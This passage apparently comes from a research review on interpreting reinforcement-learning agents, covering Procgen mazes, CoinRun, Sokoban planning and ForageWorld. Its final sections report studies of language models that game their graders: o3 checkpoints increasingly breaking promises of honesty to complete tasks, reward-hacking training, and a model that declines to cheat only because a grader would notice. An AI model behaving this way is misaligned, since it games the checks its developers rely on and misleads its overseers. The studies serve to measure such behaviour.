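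Sparse autoencoders may also need adapting to reinforcement learning. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained these autoencoders on agents for a toy problem and found interpretable features alongside many that never activated. In the Heist study, five autoencoders per layer gave similar results, but nearly all the findings come from a single checkpoint of one agent. The negative regions also appeared at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed as training continued.

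## Released networks, shared code and low cost

Students, course participants and small teams did much of the interpretability work on Procgen agents. They needed little money because the agents are cheap to train and several teams have published trained networks that anyone can download.

### What training costs

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that training PPO on one game at the hard setting for 200 million steps takes about 24 GPU-hours and 60 CPU-hours. A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, which runs and trains the network while ordinary processors (CPUs) run the game. On the easy setting, meant for people with little computing power, training for 25 million steps takes about 3 GPU-hours. Training one agent for each of the sixteen games therefore takes about 384 GPU-hours on hard and 48 on easy.

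Experiments with many agents still require a lot of computation. Cobbe and colleagues considered their comparison of training sets of different sizes too computationally demanding to repeat regularly, so they recommended a single set of 500 levels for the standard test. At 24 GPU-hours each, training 1,000 agents on a hard game would take 24,000 GPU-hours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents, but in a simplified maze.

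Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours to train each agent on a V100, a data-centre GPU. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a report on a project for a BlueDot Impact course, gives the price of renting a V100 for 30 hours as about £45. At that price, training all fifteen of the Langosco team's maze networks again would cost about £675.

Training without a GPU is possible but very slow. The BlueDot project, which also recorded video during the run, took about an hour to reach 100,000 steps on a CPU. At that speed, 25 million steps would take about ten days and 200 million about twelve weeks.

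Studying a released network takes much less compute than training one, because the researcher only has to run it. The main agent in the CoinRun vision study, whose weights can be downloaded, trained for about 2 billion steps. At the rate Cobbe and colleagues give, that would take roughly 240 GPU-hours, though the study's smaller network may have needed fewer.

### What the teams released

OpenAI published the Procgen games under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute them, and users can install them with one command. OpenAI's documentation lists options for replacing the backgrounds with plain black and the artwork with coloured rectangles. Users can also save a game's exact state and restore it later, for example to run an agent and an edited copy of that agent from the same moment. None of the options moves CoinRun's coin, so users have to change the game's source code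 to move it.

Other teams added networks and tools:

- The team behind the CoinRun vision study published the weights of its main agent, the agents trained on different numbers of levels, the agents edited to miss buzzsaws or enemies, and agents for all sixteen Procgen games. Its analysis code is part of Lucid, a library for visualizing what neural networks respond to.
- Langosco and colleagues published their altered games as procgenAISC and their training code as train-procgen-pytorch, which they based on earlier public code by Lee.
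- The same team's fifteen maze networks are also available. Each trained with the cheese in a different region, from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares in the top-right corner.
- Mini and colleagues published procgen-tools, which includes a maze editor and a way of plotting the policy as a field of arrows.

To draw the arrows, the software places the mouse on each free square in turn and runs the network once. The arrow on square s has the components

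x = π(right | s) − π(left | s)

y = π(up | s) − π(down | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a when the mouse is on that square. If the probabilities are 0.6 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.2 for up and 0.1 for down, the arrow is (0.5, 0.1) and points mostly to the right. A single plot shows what the mouse would tend to do anywhere in the maze, whereas a recorded run covers only the squares it visited. Subtracting one plot from another shows where an edit changed the policy. Opposite moves can cancel out, however, so a mouse that is equally likely to go left or right gets the same zero-length arrow as one that stays still.

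### From OpenAI's maze to a course project

The maze networks build on OpenAI's Maze game, released in December 2019. The AI Safety Camp later brought together the team that altered it. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating goal misgeneralization, and Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen. Langosco and Jacob Pfau modified the games.

David Krueger joined the team after it had posted the first version of its paper, and he proposed varying the size of the region where the cheese could appear. The fifteen released networks match this experiment and were later useful for interpretability.

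Mini and colleagues studied the networks through SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. They chose the network trained with cheese in a 5 by 5 region of the maze because it sometimes pursued the wrong goal and was large enough to be hard to understand. People can also easily picture what an agent is doing in a maze.

A participant in ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, then studied the same network for a final project and found the channels that signal which way to go. The post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, says the research probably would not have happened without procgen-tools. Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese, who had written "Decision Transformer Interpretability", mentored the project.

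Several of these people also worked on other Procgen projects. Colognese and Narmeen Oozeer collaborated on an early version of the Heist thesis described in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*. Max Chiswick helped organize the AI Safety Camp and helped Langosco and colleagues adapt their training code. He later worked with Sharkey on interpreting a CoinRun agent with memory. Because the studies share people as well as code, an assumption or mistake in one could carry over to the next.

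### Who paid for the work

The AI Safety Camp and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. Sharkey also had support from the German Research Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

SERI MATS supported Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer during the maze study. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Austin Meek a grant and provided part of Alex Turner's funding. The fund supported people on both the team that trained the maze networks and the team that interpreted them. The forum post about the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze solving policy*, also includes thanks to Lightspeed Grants.

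### Building a new game

The BlueDot project shows how far a newcomer can get with the released code. Its author wanted to recreate an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who had not released the code for it. An agent moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. When fewer than ten trees are left, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

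Here n is the current number of trees, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. The probability is about 0.22 with five trees left, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none.

The agent earns the most reward in the long run by leaving some trees standing. It learns as it plays, with no separate test levels and no resets. Early on, when trees are plentiful, it learns to chop as fast as it can. It cuts down almost all of them and then earns very little reward for a long time, so the agent itself causes the distribution shift that exposes its wrong goal.

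The author had never used C++, the language in which the Procgen games are written. OpenAI's short instructions for adding a game are to copy the file for BigFish, rename it, add it to the list of files to compile, and run the result. The code for one game is often under 300 lines. The author began with BigFish but started again from Miner, whose rules were closer to chopping trees on a grid.

Installing the software was harder. The author had to work out which versions of several packages were compatible, and patch a faulty video recorder because the newer version that fixed it could not be used with Procgen. The project ended with a playable game and a PPO agent in the early stages of training. The author had also planned to reproduce the misgeneralization and study the agent's internals, but decided this was too much for one course project.

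Experimenters can avoid C++ by using newer environments, such as the gridworlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in JAX to make level generation easier to control. Procgen's published networks are still an advantage for anyone who wants to study an existing agent.

### Many findings from a few networks

Most of the detailed evidence about what happens inside a misgeneralizing maze agent comes from one network, the one with the 5 by 5 cheese region. The other fourteen networks are of limited use for checking that evidence. Each had a different cheese region, so a difference between two networks could come from the region or from chance.

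Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the random seed could change an agent's preferences and could produce agents that behaved unlike the rest in unfamiliar levels. Training ten more networks with the 5 by 5 region and different seeds would take about 300 hours on a V100 and cost about £450 at the price above. Researchers could then check whether features such as the cheese-tracking channels usually develop.

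The main CoinRun result depends less on shared material. Shah and colleagues made their own version of the game with a movable coin and trained their own agents, which also ran past the coin. This confirms the behaviour but does not show that the agents' networks work in the same way.

A finished network also reveals little about how its goal developed. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* speculates that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then learned to seek the cheese without fully losing the earlier goal. Testing this requires checkpoints from different stages of training. The Heist thesis saved 60 checkpoints at equal intervals, which made it possible to check whether a pattern persisted as the agent learned.

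The maze studies also rely on the same level generator. After watching random mazes for a week, the ARENA participant noticed that they are more regular than they look. If rows and columns are numbered from zero, every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall. An open square with one even and one odd coordinate therefore lets the mouse move along only one axis. The network might have developed separate circuits for horizontal and vertical passages, and its clear "go up" channel might not exist in an agent trained on less regular mazes. Testing this would require writing a different maze generator and training new maze agents.

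### Two versions of CoinRun and ageing software

Findings about CoinRun come from two versions of the game. The vision study used the original, while Langosco and colleagues altered the Procgen version, which has more actions and leaves out the painted velocity squares by default. Results from one version may not carry over exactly to the other. Procgen has an option to paint the squares in certain games, but running the original game requires much older software. Cobbe and colleagues' repository for the original specifies TensorFlow 1.12 and Python 3.6. Both that repository and the training code they released for Procgen have the status "Archive", meaning that users should expect no updates.

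The Procgen repository is still open. In May 2026, the open-source software tracker ecosyste.ms listed a code upload from that March, but the latest packaged release dated from January 2022 and officially supports only Python 3.7 to 3.10. For later versions of Python, MOSAIC's *Procgen* page directs users to procgen-mirror, a re-uploaded copy. People still use the original package. It had about 174,000 downloads in one month at the end of 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, although automated installations can inflate such figures.

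OpenAI keeps the Procgen games as first released, including some known bugs, so that researchers can reproduce published results. In about 7% of Jumper levels, for example, the character starts on top of an enemy or the goal, and the episode ends after one step.

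## Testbeds that followed for interpreting agents

The most closely studied Procgen agents play short episodes, have no memory and receive no instructions. They reveal little about planning, long-term memory or goals stated in words, so researchers have studied these in other environments. In 2026, researchers also began testing whether language models aim for a high score from the program that grades their work, a proxy goal that a CoinRun agent could not have.

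### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A network with no memory can learn to time a jump well without considering later moves. Looking ahead is more important in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. One careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate model of the game to try out moves in. The researchers say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its next action accordingly.

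Each level is an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent receives the contents of each square as numbers rather than as an image. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. The agent trained for 250 million steps.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe chooses among up, down, left, right and never. For each answer k, it calculates a score

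l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 activations at that square and w_k is a list of 32 fitted weights. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights in total, it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.

As a control, the team trained similar probes on the contents of the squares instead of the activations. These did far worse, so the network must have computed information about its future moves that is hard to read directly from the board, unlike the position of the cheese in a Procgen maze. Giving a probe the activations from neighbouring squares as well barely improved its predictions, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan in the activations for the square it concerns.

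When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing. Several paths grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, the agent begins with a short route, abandons it because it is not feasible, and builds a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this way of building paths to parallelized bidirectional search, an algorithm that searches from the start and the goal at once.

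They then showed that altering the plan's representation inside the network could make the agent form and carry out a plan they had chosen. This shows that the agent uses the plans, much as inserting false cheese signals showed that the maze agent uses its cheese-tracking channels.

The 2024 Sokoban study by Taufeeque, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that single channels were easy to interpret and that DRC agents perform better with extra computation. This improvement could be a sign of planning, or of complicated rules of thumb that take time to apply. Bush, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that their agent began to benefit from extra computation at about the point in training when the plans appeared.

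This is closer to the searching network that Hubinger and colleagues imagined than anything found in the Procgen agents. But Bush and colleagues trained and tested their agent on the same kind of level, so its plans could serve either the intended goal or a proxy that coincides with it on those levels. Telling the two apart would require changing the test levels, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

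### Memory and predators in ForageWorld

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld to study agents with methods from neuroscience and animal behaviour research. Unlike a Sokoban agent, which sees the whole board, an agent in ForageWorld has to remember places it can no longer see.

The agent lives in a generated arena of 96 by 96 squares and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It eats cows, which become scarce where it has hunted, and drinks from lakes, which never run dry. Predators appear near food and chase the agent when they see it. Sleep restores energy but leaves the agent unable to move. The reward at each step is

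R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

Each sign is +1 if the quantity is above 5 (half its maximum) and −1 if it is below. The agent therefore earns 0.5 when all four quantities are high and 0.3 when one is low, and it loses reward when three are low. No single object is the goal, as the coin is in CoinRun, so an observer has to infer the agent's priorities from how it divides its time.

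The main agent is trained with PPO and has a recurrent network with a memory of 512 numbers. In a new arena, it first explores in widening loops, then returns directly to food patches it has found. Agents without memory did much worse. Experienced agents ate about once every 95 steps and spent about a quarter of their time asleep.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a regression to the agent's choices of patch, using its past experience of each patch. The agent preferred patches where it had eaten less and avoided those where it had met more predators, but closeness to water made no difference. The method resembles the regressions on the maze-solving mouse and has a similar weakness. A patch where the agent has eaten less probably has more cows left, so the regression can't show whether the agent is responding to how much it has eaten there or to how many cows remain.

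They also trained a decoder to predict, from the agent's memory at one moment, its position some number of steps earlier or later, relative to its current position. They fitted the decoder to the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. Successfully predicting a future position is consistent with planning, but it may also reflect the direction the agent is already walking, so it is weaker evidence of planning than the interventions in Sokoban.

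In some experiments, the agent also had to report its position relative to its starting point, which trained the network to store that information. Without this task, agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, apparently because they lost track of where they were. The problem wasn't visible in the reward curves, which supports studying behaviour in detail.

### From a small transformer to a language model

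In 2023, Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese published an early study of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, acting as an agent. The one-layer model had to reach a green square on a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. It was a decision transformer, which learns from recorded play and receives a target reward as part of its input. It headed for the green square when the target was 0.9 and avoided it when the target was −1.

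The network had two attention heads, components that move information between parts of the input. Switching off one head made the agent walk into obstacles when its target was high. Switching off the other could make it enter the green square even when its target was −1. The analysis also explained why early versions avoided both the green square and obstacles. The game's code used the number 8 for the green square and 6 for an obstacle, so the network's input for an obstacle was three quarters of its input for the goal. Bloom regarded the work as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence.

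Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about a language model that reads its goal in a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights. They wrote each grid as text, with one token (the unit of text a language model processes) per square, and asked the model to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes.

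The model chose optimal moves less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These changes would have exposed a CoinRun-style habit of always heading in one direction.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves brought it closer to the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

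This behaviour resembles that of the Keys and Chests agent, which collected keys it could not use, but the evidence for a learned goal is weaker here. The model made few non-optimal moves in the grids without a door, and some of these would have brought it closer to the key by chance. In the grid with two paths, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, chance could explain the difference.

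The team also trained probes on the model's activations to reconstruct its map of the grid, its distance from the goal and its planned moves. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The activations contained more about the layout and later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

Such a map could help distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal. If the model moves away from the real goal but towards where its internal map places it, the map is wrong, but the model may still have the right goal. Arghal and colleagues found that the model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded information. However, recovering the map required nonlinear probes, which can do more of the computation themselves than the 160-weight probes in Sokoban, so their success is weaker evidence of what the model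 has already computed.

### Testing whether a model seeks reward

In reinforcement learning for language models, an automated grader often scores the model's answers. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the CoinRun agent as an earlier example of this ambiguity and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

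Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that considers cheating on a coding test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. That model seeks reward without hacking it. A CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin does neither, since it earns no reward and has no concept of a grader.

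Højmark and colleagues separate the two goals by changing what the model believes, much as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. They don't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve it or recognize the test and answer accordingly. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. A second world reverses these preferences.
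2. Have a language model expand each description into a large set of documents, such as news articles and company memos, with about 4,600 per authority.
3. Train one copy of the model on documents from the first world and another copy on documents from the second.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what each authority prefers, not how AI models respond, so the model can't just imitate them. The second authority is necessary because a model may infer one authority's wishes from another's. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

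For a feature f, such as using double quotes, the measure is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the model uses f when it believes the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers the alternative. The second term uses the rate when those beliefs are reversed. The logit of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps differences near 0% and 100% from looking too small. A positive Δ_f means the model tends to follow what it believes the grader prefers.

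To validate the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. The team then applied the method to intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints' preference for the grader rose during the run, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

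Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes grader rewards task completion (%) | Believes grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The columns are more informative than either rate alone because the documents also changed the model's behaviour in general. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

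Reward-hacking training had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the same family as GPT-OSS-20B. The unmodified model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to hack its reward shifted by an average of 86.

The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so the failed replication doesn't explain why o3 changed.

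### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology to describe how training can spread a trait that it never directly rewards. A trait here is any measurable property of a model's answers, and s is its score for a particular answer. If ω is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, the average level of the trait changes by

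ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive when answers with the trait become more probable. The second term applies only if an answer's score changes, as it can when researchers measure the trait from activations. Suppose half of all answers have a trait, scores stay fixed, and an update makes each answer with the trait 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely. The share with the trait then rises by 0.05, from 50% to 55%, whether or not the trait helped earn the reward.

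Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model was right. Across training runs, the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90%. When at least half were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, and the equation closely matched the change.

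The suggestion is a proxy, like the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, but a much less reliable one. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, whereas here the model still relied on the proxy when it was wrong half the time. One likely reason is that the arithmetic was hard for such a small model. A random guess among four options is right only 25% of the time, so following a suggestion that is right 50% of the time is clearly better than guessing.

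### Does variety correct the goal?

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a second framework, which splits a change in a trait into the parts caused by different training pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, proposes the same hypothesis and uses a simple model to show how it could happen. In each environment, the expected reward is

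pS + (1 − p)L

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Reward-seeking starts out rare but is initially more effective, so S is greater than L. In a single environment, L can catch up before p has grown much, and reward-seeking then has no further advantage.

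Suppose a habit of reasoning about reward transfers between environments, but local skills hardly do. Each added environment then speeds up the growth of p more than that of L. Reward-seeking dominates above a threshold number of environments, and this threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

The result depends heavily on those assumptions. *Physics of RL* calls several of them unrealistic, including that improving a local skill does nothing for a model that reasons about reward. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied environments might therefore favour useful general skills at least as much as reward-seeking.

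The prediction seems to contradict CoinRun, where varying the coin's position corrected the agent's goal, but the same mechanism could explain both results. Variety penalizes strategies that work only in some training situations. Running right becomes one of these when the coin's position varies, while going to the coin, which is what the designers want, works in every level. In language-model training, following the developers' intentions and pleasing the grader may both work in every environment, so variety alone need not favour following the developers' intentions.

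Højmark and colleagues also argue that adding situations in which the two goals conflict may not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader earns a high reward in those situations too. Choosing training environments by regret would have the same difficulty, because such a model has little or no regret. If the grader is wrong, training can even favour the reward-seeking model over one that does what the developers intended. CoinRun does not have this problem, because its reward is correct wherever the coin lies.

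The type of variety also matters, since extra CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place do not correct the agent's goal. The simple model includes the number of environments and how well learning carries over between them, but not which features differ.

The o3 results fit the prediction but do not test it, because they compare earlier and later checkpoints of one run rather than models trained on more and less varied environments. A direct test would train copies of the same model on different numbers of environments, using the same total computation, and measure how strongly each copy sides with the grader.
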